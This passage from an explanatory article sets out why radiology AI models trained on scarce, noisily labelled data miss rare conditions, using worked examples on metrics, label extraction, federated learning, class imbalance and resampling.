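# Why radiology AI trained on scarce data fails on rare conditions despite good retrospective results

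## What radiology models do and how they are tested

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images, chiefly X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for signs of disease. Most current systems are deep learning models, which are large mathematical functions that developers fit to example images instead of programming with explicit rules. Hospitals use them to mark suspicious spots on mammograms, move urgent head scans up the reading list and measure tumours. Radiology has more AI products than any other medical specialty. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025. Of the 792 authorisations in the last three years of that period, 614 were for radiology.

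Radiology models often do well on stored examinations with a known diagnosis but much less well on rare conditions. A rare condition here means a disease, finding or disease subtype that appears in few of the examinations a model is trained or used on. *Foundation models for radiology* (de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing one likely reason for the gap, which is that conventional models need a lot of data.

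### From image to flag

A radiology model takes in an image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of these grids. Segmentation models label every pixel, detection models draw a box around a suspicious region, and classification models give the whole image a score. Classification is the simplest of these tasks, and it is enough to illustrate most of what goes wrong with rare conditions.

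A chest X-ray model usually scores many findings at once. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which each entry had to produce 30 scores per image. The findings ranged from common ones, such as an enlarged heart, to uncommon ones, such as hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together in the space around the lung).

Each score lies between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. An image that scores 0.6 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. The score can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 60 percent of the images that score 0.6 actually show the disease. Dong and colleagues found that several entries ranked images well but gave probabilities that were far off.

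Choosing the threshold is a clinical decision. A low threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. For rare but serious diseases such as malignant brain tumours, users may prefer a high threshold, because a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy or operation. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) explain in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, that the model then misses more true cases. A missed rare tumour can therefore result from a deliberately high threshold as well as from a poor model. Some certified products do not let the hospital change the threshold.

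### Learning from labelled examples

Developers usually train radiology models by supervised learning. They collect images and attach a label to each, such as "pneumothorax present" for a collapsed lung. The model starts with more or less arbitrary internal numbers, called weights, and produces a score for each image. A formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. The weights come to encode whatever image pattern best separates the labelled positives from the rest, since developers don't specify what a collapsed lung looks like.

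Labels vary a good deal in quality. The best ones rest on a reference standard, the most trustworthy answer available, such as a pathologist's report on removed tissue or the agreement of two experienced radiologists. Reference standards are expensive to obtain, so large training sets mostly take their labels from radiologists' written reports. The competition's training set held 142,928 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive, with labels that software had extracted from the reports. If no extracted label matched a finding, the organisers recorded that finding as absent. For the test images, they used labels that radiologists had reviewed.

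A model can fit its training images closely and still fail on new ones, so developers divide their data into three parts. The training set adjusts the weights. The validation set guides choices such as when to stop training and where to put the threshold. The test set stays untouched until the end. Kline, Kitamura and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*, offer a split of 70, 15 and 15 percent as a model, and they want it made by patient, not by image. Otherwise two scans of the same person can land on both sides of the line, and the test partly measures recognition of a familiar chest. (The word "validation" causes endless confusion here, because medical papers also use "external validation" for a test at another hospital.)

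The split leaves few cases of rare conditions in the test set. Kline and colleagues illustrate their advice with a dataset of 1,200 examinations. A test set of 15 percent would contain 180 examinations, including three or four cases of a disease present in 2 percent of examinations. It would most likely contain no cases of a disease present in one examination per thousand, in which case the final score would not show how well the model detects that disease.

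### Five measures on one table

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, 20 of them have the disease, and a model scores them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Model's score | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80–1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50–0.79 | 6 | 39 |
| 0.20–0.49 | 2 | 151 |
| 0.00–0.19 | 2 | 780 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

Prevalence, the share of examinations that show the condition, is 2 percent. With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags 65 patients, 16 of them correctly.

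- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- **Specificity** is the share of unaffected patients that it leaves unflagged: 931 of 980, or 95 percent.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 16 of 65, or about 25 percent. It falls as prevalence falls, even when sensitivity and specificity stay put.

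Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, comes to 94.7 percent. A program that never flagged anyone would score 98.

The other two measures need no threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and the model ranks about 92 percent of them correctly, counting a tie within a row as half, so the AUROC is 0.92. Most of the correctly ranked pairs are easy, since over 14,000 of them compare one of the 18 higher-scoring patients with the disease to one of the 780 healthy patients in the bottom row.

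Average precision ignores those easy wins. It is calculated by going down the table from the highest scores, taking the positive predictive value of everything flagged so far, and weighting it by the share of true cases that the latest row added. The first row adds half the cases at a predictive value of 50 percent, the next adds 30 percent at 25 percent, and the last two add 10 percent each, at 8 and 2 percent. The weighted sum is 0.33, much lower than the AUROC of 0.92 for the same model on the same patients, but still far above chance. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that average precision has no fixed chance level such as 0.5. The level depends on prevalence, and here it is about 0.02. Averaging the measure over several findings gives mean average precision, or mAP, which Dong and colleagues used to rank the competition because AUROC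 can mislead when negatives vastly outnumber positives.

With only 20 cases of the disease, four of the five measures are also imprecise. The exception is specificity, which is calculated from the 980 patients without the disease. One more missed case would lower sensitivity from 80 to 75 percent, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 56 to 94 percent.

### The ladder of evidence

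The same measures provide stronger or weaker evidence depending on where the patients came from. The weakest test is the held-out retrospective test, which uses stored examinations that developers set aside from their own collection. The hospital, scanners and reporting habits are the same as in training.

An external test uses data from an institution that supplied no training data. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) compared internal and external results in six studies and found a median drop in AUROC of only about 0.03. Specificity could fall much further. When one model for neck fractures was tested on a new group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity held steady (85 percent before, 86 after) but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent, although the reviewers rated that study at high risk of bias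 because of how it selected patients. Six studies is a small sample, but the same article cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81 percent did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUROC.

Many models are never externally validated. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in 40 of 213 studies. Most of those 40 used the term "external" loosely and tested on another public benchmark, for example by training on the 2020 edition of a well-known brain tumour collection and testing on the 2021 edition.

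In a prospective study, researchers fix the plan before enrolling patients as they arrive, so they cannot pick convenient cases afterwards. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the public summaries of 717 authorised radiology devices and found prospective testing for 33 of them, about 5 percent. For European products, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, classed 16 percent of 421 published papers as prospective. Of all 421 papers, 57 percent measured the software's accuracy on its own, and only about a quarter examined later effects, such as those on radiologists' decisions, treatment, patients' health or costs. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* pooled 15 studies, none of them prospective.

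The strongest test is a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the software and can therefore show whether the software changes their outcomes. Breast screening software has been tested this way in the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,915 women, but few other products have comparable evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered clinical trial of any kind. The search relied on trial links in FDA documents, so the true number is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher for such trials to be common.

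Moving to later stages of testing does not by itself help with rare conditions, because the number of patients often shrinks at each stage. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned trial of one chest X-ray system. The developers had first tested the system on 1,092 stored X-rays from outside their training data, and had then tested the part that names individual findings on 30 patients in real time. A disease with a prevalence of 2 percent is more likely than not to be absent from a group of 30 patients. A prospective study of that size can show that a system breaks down in daily use, but has almost no chance of showing that it overlooks an uncommon tumour.

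### Three meanings of "rare"

Writers on medical AI use the word "rare" loosely. Dong and colleagues call a finding rare if its frequency is 0.1 to 1 percent, and very rare if it is below 0.1 percent. Klontzas and colleagues, in advice on choosing a measure, call anything rare that fewer than 40 percent of patients have. Rarity involves three separate questions, and a disease can be rare on one and common on another.

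A disease can be rare in the population, among the scans at a particular clinic, or in the training set. How often it appears in a clinic's scans depends on whom the clinic scans, and how often it appears in the training set depends on what someone collected and labelled.

Breast cancer is a common disease, but it is rare among screening examinations because nearly all the women who attend are healthy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the MASAI trial found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 6.4 with AI support. At 5 per 1,000, a million stored examinations contain about 5,000 cancers, and developers can train a model on all of them and as few of the normal mammograms as they like. The model therefore has plenty of cancers to learn from, although the low prevalence still produces false alarms in use.

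A finding can also be common in patients but missing from the labels a model is trained on. Scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, is common on chest X-rays, but the organisers of CXR-LT 2026 withheld its label from the training data to test how models would perform on a finding they had no labelled examples of.

Many tumours are rare in all three senses. Sarcomas, the cancers of bone and soft tissue, affect few people, appear in few scans outside specialist centres, and yield few labelled images. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* covers 325 studies, but more research groups do not increase the number of patients, so a sarcoma model still has few cases to learn from or be tested on.

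### Good averages, missed diseases

In CXR-LT 2026, which used real test images and labels reviewed by radiologists, AUROC was generally high across the teams, but every team did worse on rare findings than on common ones. The best entry reached a mean average precision of 0.585 over all 30 labels. Part of the gap between rare and common findings may come from the metric, since the chance level of average precision falls with prevalence. The organisers nonetheless conclude that current methods still have difficulty learning what uncommon abnormalities look like, even though most teams used techniques meant to correct for the imbalance.

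A model can therefore be accurate on average when tested on real stored cases and still miss most cases of one disease, even if the testing is honest and the counts are correct. Suppose a model detects 90 percent of cases for each of 29 findings and 20 percent for the thirtieth. Its average sensitivity across the 30 findings is still nearly 88 percent. If the developers instead pool all the cases, and the thirtieth finding accounts for one case in every thousand, the overall sensitivity is 89.9 percent.

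## Why rare conditions have so few labelled examples

Before a model can learn from a case of a rare disease, the patient has to have a scan, the hospital has to let developers use it, and someone has to establish the diagnosis and record it in a form the training program can read. Some cases are lost at each step. These losses hardly matter for a common disease, but there may be only ten cases of a rare one to begin with.

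### Ten cases in 100,000 examinations

A finding present in 1 of 10,000 examinations will appear about 10 times in an archive of 100,000, though chance alone can make the count 4 or 17. If there are ten, the usual split between training and evaluation leaves only about seven for training.

Even a large archive may hold only a few examples of a rare condition. PadChest, the Spanish collection behind the CXR-LT 2026 competition, holds chest X-rays that radiologists at one hospital reported between 2009 and 2017. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) lists 19,850 examinations with lung infiltrates among the collection's 109,931, but only 14 with dextrocardia, a heart that lies on the right side of the chest, and 14 with Chilaiditi sign, a loop of bowel between the liver and the diaphragm. The hospital contributed about 12,000 examinations a year. At that rate, it would need more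 than 800 years to collect 1,000 cases of a finding that occurs once in 10,000 examinations.

The labelled images of a rare disease can come from even fewer patients, so ten positive images might show only two people. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, examined ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which 151 patients with more than 50 films each supplied about a tenth of the images. Many of these patients were probably in intensive care, where staff take an X-ray every day and little changes from one to the next.

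### Scattered cases and closed archives

For many rare diseases, there are enough patients in the world to train a model, but no single hospital sees more than a few of them. For example, half of the children's cancer centres in Europe each give radiotherapy to fewer than 25 children a year, according to a survey cited in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (Ding, Knoll and colleagues, 2026). Children also account for less than 1 percent of the cases in public medical imaging datasets.

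Pooling the images is slow, mainly because of privacy law. *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains that HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe allow hospitals to share patient data but require safeguards and formal approvals. Many hospitals can't or won't go through the process. Access to public collections can be restricted too. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96 teams applied to enter the 2024 competition, and the organisers admitted the 61 that could prove they had permission to use MIMIC-CXR, the Boston archive it drew on. Dong and colleagues switched to other archives for the 2026 edition, partly because access to the earlier data had become more restricted.

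### Confirming the diagnosis

Dextrocardia can be confirmed from the image alone, but a sarcoma has to be confirmed by a pathologist who examines the tissue. A vague shadow in the lung may need months of follow-up before doctors know what it was. The diagnosis is often recorded in a different computer system from the image, or at the specialist centre that took over the patient's care. If developers have images from ten patients but can trace the outcome for only half of them, they have five confirmed cases.

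Bustos and colleagues used 174 labels for findings that a radiologist can assert from the image alone, and a separate set of 19 for diagnoses, such as pneumonia, that a radiologist can only propose. They did not check these diagnoses against patients' health records, so the diagnoses remain unconfirmed. Even for pneumonia, a common disease, the uncertainty is considerable. They cite research in which diagnoses made from symptoms and a chest X-ray had false positives and false negatives of up to 30 percent each.

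Labelling also takes radiologists' time, which is already in short supply. De Almeida and colleagues describe a workload that radiology departments struggle to meet, and they doubt, for economic, legal and ethical reasons, that large, balanced, annotated datasets are always realistic. *PadChest-GR* (2024) describes the part of PadChest that radiologists reviewed finding by finding, which contains 4,555 examinations, about 4 percent of the archive. Fourteen radiologists worked on it, and two independently checked each finding. A random sample of that size would more likely than not contain no case of a finding that occurs in one in 10,000 examinations.

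### Labels extracted from reports

Most training labels therefore come from software that reads the reports. Older programs use rules to search for words that describe a finding, check for a negation such as "no evidence of", and record the finding as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Newer programs use a neural network trained on hand-labelled reports, or a large language model that follows written instructions. For PadChest, physicians labelled 27,593 reports and a neural network labelled the other 82,338. Only 4 of the 14 dextrocardia cases were in the hand-labelled part, so the network had very few examples of how radiologists word the finding.

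The labelling software makes some crude mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report on a lymphoma patient in which the radiologist found no sign of pneumonia. The labelling program recorded the image as positive for both pneumonia and lung cancer. When Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 ChestX-ray14 images labelled "emphysema", only 7 showed the lung disease of that name. Most of the others showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin.

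Even a much better program produces mostly wrong positive labels when a finding is rare enough. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 images, a finding has a prevalence of 0.1 percent, and the labelling software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent. The software labels 90 of the 100 true cases as positive, but it also wrongly labels about 500 of the other 99,900 images as positive. Only about 15 percent of the roughly 590 positive labels are correct, even though the software labels 99.5 percent of all the images correctly.

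The table applies the same software to findings of different prevalence.

| Prevalence | True cases | True cases labelled positive | False positive labels | Share of positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 450 | 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The number of false positives barely changes from row to row because nearly every image is negative in all four rows, but the number of true cases does change. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the specificity would have to be about 99.91 percent for half the positive labels to be right. The software also misses 10 of the 100 true cases, and these go into the training set as negatives.

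A rare finding doesn't always get bad labels. Hernia was the rarest label in ChestX-ray14, at less than 0.5 percent of images, yet Oakden-Rayner judged 94 percent of the hernia labels he checked to be right. That implies a specificity above 99.97 percent for this one finding. A likely reason is that "hernia" rarely means anything else in a chest X-ray report, whereas "emphysema" has two common meanings. (He also came across many hernias that the software had missed.)

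An overall score for the labelling software can hide such differences. Bustos and colleagues measured theirs with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. On a test of 500 sentences, the software scored 0.939 when they pooled all the labels, but 0.491 when they averaged the scores label by label, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. The small test may explain part of the gap, since 500 sentences can't contain many examples of each of 193 labels, but the software clearly did much worse on some labels than the pooled score suggests.

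### Better software, same reports

Language models have improved labelling. In *CLEAR* (2025), a labeller built on a language model beat both a rule-based program and an older neural network. It did especially well on uncommon findings, such as fractures, and on findings that the rule-based program lacked adequate rules for.

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities. The new labels matched the dataset's existing ones 96.4 percent of the time overall, but only 79.4 percent of the time for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed 99 of these lymphadenopathy disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91. Some of the old positive labels seem to have come from reports that only mentioned small lymph nodes.

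On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, a majority vote of three language models reached an average F1 of 0.96, against 0.94 for the old labels. That is a good result for the 18 abnormalities, but 100 reports are too few to distinguish a specificity of 99.5 percent from 99.95 percent, and for a rare finding that difference determines whether most of the positive labels are wrong. Radiologists also often want to correct the labels a language model suggests. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), most of the radiologists' votes were against fully accepting the suggested labels in 619 of 1,000 cases. Those votes included "agree mostly", so many of the corrections may have been small.

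No labelling software can recover what the radiologist left out of the report. Oakden-Rayner notes that radiologists skip findings that are already known or don't matter to the doctor who ordered the scan, and sometimes write only that nothing has changed. Developers usually label a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it. Yamagishi and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to do so, and *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), an audit of labels for 2,160 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, also counts "not mentioned" as negative. A radiologist who is looking for a collapsed lung may not mention an odd but harmless rib, and the image then becomes a training example of a chest without that abnormality.

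Wrong labels do similar damage when they are used to test a model. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 10 percent and a labeller that found every true case but had a specificity of 90 percent. The labeller therefore produced 1,000 true positives and 900 false ones. A perfect model would flag only the 1,000 true cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 53 percent. By the same reasoning, a perfect model tested against the 590 positive labels in the example above would appear to have a sensitivity of 15 percent.

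The error can also inflate a model's test score. Oakden-Rayner warns that a model trained and tested on labels from the same software can learn to reproduce the software's mistakes. A model that flags air under the skin as emphysema would score well on ChestX-ray14, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

### Checking candidates by hand

A practical compromise is to use the reports to choose which images radiologists check. In the worked example, they can't check all 100,000 images, but they can check the 590 that the software labelled positive. They would find 90 true cases and miss the 10 that the software overlooked.

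Dong and colleagues built an external test set from the NIH collection in a similar way. They screened by report for six findings whose labels they had withheld from training, and found 159 candidate X-rays. Two radiologists, each with five years' experience, read all 159 independently. Both confirmed a target finding in 30. They disagreed on 53, and a third radiologist with 21 years' experience reviewed those and kept 49. The other 76 were excluded without dispute. The final set had 79 images, including three of infarction (lung tissue that has died for lack of blood) and one of osteopenia (low bone density).

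The first two radiologists disagreed on 49 of the 79 images in the final set. If the third reader was right, one of the two had missed each of those 49, so either of them working alone would have missed about 25 of the 79 on average. Hospitals that can afford only one reader per image will lose some of their few rare cases this way. Requiring readers to agree also leaves few examples. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently. For four of the five findings shown, less than 1 percent of the images had a positive label from all five radiologists. A developer who accepted only unanimous positives would have fewer than five examples of each of those four findings.

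### Findings outside the label list

A case can pass every earlier step and still be missing from the labelled examples because the dataset has no label for it. Developers choose the list of findings in advance, and the list is always short compared with what can appear on a scan. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings. Their own competition had 45 labels, which was a lot for the field.

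When the organisers of the 2026 competition prepared PadChest, they mapped its labels for nearly 200 findings and diagnoses onto a list of 30. They gave each training image a row of 30 numbers, with a 1 for every listed finding that the original labels recorded and a 0 for every other. An image whose only abnormality was not on the list therefore received 30 zeros. Dextrocardia is not on the list, so an X-ray that showed only dextrocardia would most likely have received 30 zeros, even if a radiologist had described the condition correctly and a physician had labelled it by hand.

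Dong and colleagues warn that a row of zeros does not mean a normal chest. "Normal" is one of the 30 labels, so a healthy patient's image should have a 1 in that position. For the other 29 labels, however, the training program treats an image with an unlisted disease exactly like a healthy one, as an example without any of those findings. The only signal the model gets that something is wrong with the patient is the 0 for "normal".

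Some datasets label abnormal images as having no finding. In MIMIC-CXR, the original "No Finding" label meant only that none of the other listed findings was present. When the organisers of CXR-LT lengthened the list, some images with that label turned out to have one of the newly added abnormalities. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a "Normal" label that required a report with no heart or lung abnormality. A longer list gives more findings their own labels, but many of the new labels will have only a handful of positives. Broad labels avoid that problem by grouping several diseases together, but they hide the rare ones inside a common category.

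### Pooling cases

The obvious remedy for having only ten cases is to pool them with cases from other hospitals. A disease registry does this by enrolling patients with a given diagnosis from many hospitals, and it usually records the confirmed diagnosis and later outcome. If it also stores scans, it can supply labels that no program could extract from a radiology report. Multi-hospital image archives collect cases more broadly. De Almeida and colleagues belong to a network that links five EU-funded consortia developing and testing imaging AI across institutions. Both registries and archives usually require images to leave the hospital, which the privacy rules restrict.

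Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without moving their images. A central server sends the same model to every hospital, and each hospital trains it on its own scans. The hospitals send back only the adjusted weights, which the server averages into one model, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more cases. The cycle then repeats. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* applies the method to microscope images of collagen VI–related dystrophies, a group of rare inherited muscle diseases, using data from the NIH and University College London. The researchers counted on each site to supply types of case that were scarce at the other.

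Ding and colleagues studied 310 CT scans from 272 children with kidney tumours or neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue. Utrecht supplied 229 of the scans and Heidelberg 81. The Utrecht cohort was national and covered about ten years, which gives an idea of how slowly such cases accumulate. The task was to outline healthy organs so that radiotherapy could spare them, not to diagnose the tumour. Labels were much easier to get for this task because doctors had already drawn many of the outlines to plan treatment, and the researchers used existing models to fill in the missing ones.

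Models trained at one hospital did somewhat worse at the other, while the federated model did well at both. The average gain was small, between 0.003 and 0.007 on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit was clearer in the 16 children who had only one kidney left after surgery. In these children, the model trained only in Heidelberg outlined a nonexistent kidney 10 times, the Utrecht model 3 times and the federated model twice. But the federated model missed the left kidney entirely in three scans of two children, one with a kidney at hip level and one with a very small kidney. Presumably neither hospital had enough children like these for the model to learn from.

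Federated learning also takes a lot of organisation. In this study, firewalls prevented the two hospitals from connecting directly, so the researchers passed the model weights through a cloud storage service. They still needed consent and ethics approval at both sites. Ding and colleagues cite a review which found that only 5.2 percent of published federated learning studies in healthcare ran the method across real institutions, while most of the others simulated it.

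Pooling increases the number of cases but does not improve the quality of the labels. If ten hospitals each have 100,000 images and all use the labelling software from the earlier example, together they have 900 correct positive labels and about 5,000 wrong ones. The share of positive labels that are correct is still 15 percent.

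## What training does with a handful of positive cases

Suppose a training set of 100,000 images includes ten correctly labelled cases of a rare disease. Ordinary training makes poor use of them because ten images barely affect the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, and because a model with millions of weights can fit ten images without learning what the disease looks like. Most standard remedies give the ten images more influence but can't make them more varied.

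### Rare cases in the average loss

The loss is the error formula that guides training. For yes-or-no findings, developers usually use binary cross-entropy. If the model gives an image a probability *p* of showing the finding, the loss is −ln *p* when the label is positive and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is negative. For a positive image, the loss is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 and about 6.9 if *p* is 0.001.

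The training program reduces the average over all images. If π is the prevalence in the training set, that average splits into two parts:

average loss = π × (average loss on positives) + (1 − π) × (average loss on negatives)

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, positives have a weight of 0.001 in the average loss and negatives 0.999. A new model that scores every image 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. The model can cut this to 0.008 by scoring every image 0.001, whatever the image shows. Nearly 99 percent of the possible improvement therefore comes from learning that the finding is rare, and only about 1 percent from learning to recognise it. In a model for 30 findings, that 1 percent is also averaged with the losses for the other 29.

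A rare positive has a strong effect when it comes up. With cross-entropy, the size of the correction to an image's score is proportional to the difference between *p* and the label. Once the model scores every image 0.001, the correction from a positive image is 999 times as large as the correction from a negative one. But training processes the images in small batches, and few batches contain a positive. *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Sulake, 2026) describes the fifth-place entry in CXR-LT 2026, which used batches of eight. At that size, one pass through 100,000 images takes 12,500 batches, and at most ten of them contain any of the ten positives.

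### Evidence of 999 to 1

Even a perfectly trained model would give many rare cases a low score. The reason is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease):

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The prior odds depend only on prevalence. The likelihood ratio is the strength of the evidence in the image, or how many times more often such an image occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The posterior odds are the product of the two.

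At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds of disease are 1 to 999, so the image evidence must favour disease by 999 to 1 before the probability of disease reaches 0.5. At a prevalence of 10 percent, 9 to 1 is enough.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and an X-ray shows a pattern that is 200 times as common in patients with the disease as in everyone else. Despite this very strong evidence, the posterior odds are only 200 to 999, or a probability of about 0.17, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't flag the image. The model's score of 0.17 is correct, because about five in six patients with such an image don't have the disease. The problem is the threshold, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and few doctors would accept that for a serious disease.

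### Two ways to miss a case

Most of an image model's layers turn the image into a list of numbers, known as features or the representation. A final layer, the classifier, multiplies the features by weights and adds the results to get a score for each finding. The model can miss a case because the cut-off for a good score is poorly chosen, or because the features don't capture the disease at all.

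If the missed cases score about 0.17 and nearly all healthy patients score below 0.01, the model ranks the cases well. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 catches the missed cases but also causes some false alarms. The developers need no new training data for this, but they need enough positive cases to choose the new threshold sensibly.

A model's failure to learn one form of a condition is harder to fix. A collapsed lung can look like a large dark area in one patient and a faint line near the collarbone in another. If all the training cases show the large dark area, the model may have no feature that responds to the faint line. A patient with the faint line then gets about the same score as a healthy one, and a threshold low enough to flag this patient would also flag a large share of healthy people.

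In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a network on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with between 5 and 1,280 training images for each. On a balanced test set, it correctly classified 65.9 percent of images of kinds with more than 100 training images, but only 7.7 percent of images of kinds with fewer than 20. To separate the learned features from the final layer that classifies images, the researchers then froze the features and retrained only that layer, showing it every kind of object equally often. Accuracy rose to 27.0 percent on the rare kinds and fell to 61.5 percent on the common ones.

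The frozen features held information about the rare classes that the original final layer had not used, but rebalancing that layer closed less than half of the gap. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to features that lack information needed to recognize those classes, and some may come from fitting even the final layer to so few examples.

Having few images doesn't always leave such a gap. Kang and colleagues reached about the same accuracy for rare and common species in a collection of photographs of 8,142 species by rescaling the final layer's weights. This probably worked because a rare species shares most of its visible features with common relatives. Common diseases may likewise help a model recognize some rare ones that look similar, but they won't help with a disease that has an unusual appearance. Each photograph also has only one label, while an X-ray can have several, and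 the photographs' labels are usually more reliable.

### Memorising ten images

A model can fit a few positive images by coincidence. Suppose a training set has 100,000 images, ten of them positive. Suppose also that a network can compute 100,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether one small patch is brighter than the next, and each is true of a random half of the images. A given feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true of all ten positives, so about 98 features will be. In the training data, each of these looks like evidence for the disease with a likelihood ratio of 2. Fourteen of them together give a ratio of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, which is more than the 9,999 needed to raise the probability of disease from ten in 100,000 to 0.5.

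The model would therefore score all ten training cases correctly, but would score a new patient with the disease no higher than a healthy one. With 1,000 varied positives, the chance that they all share an irrelevant feature is practically zero. Real networks don't hold a list of random features, but the largest network Sulake tested has about 198 million weights, so many coincidental matches are possible. Developers may not notice the problem, since a validation set with one or two cases can't reveal it reliably.

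The third-placed entry in CXR-LT 2026 may have memorised some of its training data. Dong and colleagues ran the entries on a sample of 300 training images, where this entry reached a mean average precision of 0.652, compared with 0.460 on the real test. The winner's scores were almost equal, at 0.591 and 0.585. The sample is small and its mix of cases may have differed from the test's, so the third team's gap could have other causes.

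### Showing rare cases more often

Resampling changes how often the training program draws each image. Kang and colleagues describe the common variants with one formula, in which the chance of drawing from a class with *n* images is proportional to *n* to the power *q*. If one class has 10,000 images and another has 10, the rare class supplies 0.1 percent of the draws when *q* = 1 (the natural mix), about 3 percent when *q* = ½, and half when *q* = 0.

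In the photograph experiment, training the whole network on equal draws from each kind raised accuracy on the rare kinds from 7.7 to 15.5 percent. Square-root sampling gave 17.0 percent, and moving gradually from natural to equal draws gave 19.4 percent. Training the features on the natural mix and rebalancing only the final layer did better than all three, at 27.0 percent. Resampling from the start seems to make the features worse, perhaps because the network sees the same few images so often.

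The winners of CXR-LT 2026 used a milder version, described in *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Their program repeats each image according to the rarest finding it shows. If *f* is the frequency of that finding and *T* is a chosen cut-off, the repeat factor is the square root of *T*/*f*, with a minimum of 1 and an upper cap. With a cut-off of 1 percent, a finding present in 1 of 10,000 images would get a factor of 10, while raising its frequency to the cut-off would take a factor of 100. An X-ray often shows several findings, so repeating one for a rare hernia can also repeat a common finding, such as an enlarged heart.

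Showing a model the same ten images 100 times each gives it no new examples. Developers usually rotate, shift, enlarge or mirror the copies, which makes it harder for the model to memorise exact pixels. But a rotated image of a large lung collapse doesn't teach the model what a small one looks like. Some variations can also remove the feature that distinguishes a rare finding. Several CXR-LT teams trained on mirrored X-rays, which is mostly harmless for the competition's 30 findings. However, mirroring a normal chest X-ray puts the heart on the right, so a model trained this way would have trouble learning to recognise dextrocardia, in which the heart really is on the right.

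### Weighting the loss

Reweighting multiplies the losses of images without changing the images themselves. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, multiplying the loss of every positive by 999 gives the positives and negatives equal total weight. With unlimited data, this would multiply the model's posterior odds by 999, as would showing it each positive 999 times. An image with a likelihood ratio of 200 would then score 0.995 instead of 0.17. The score would no longer be a true probability, but the ranking of the images would be unchanged, so in this ideal case weighting the positives has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

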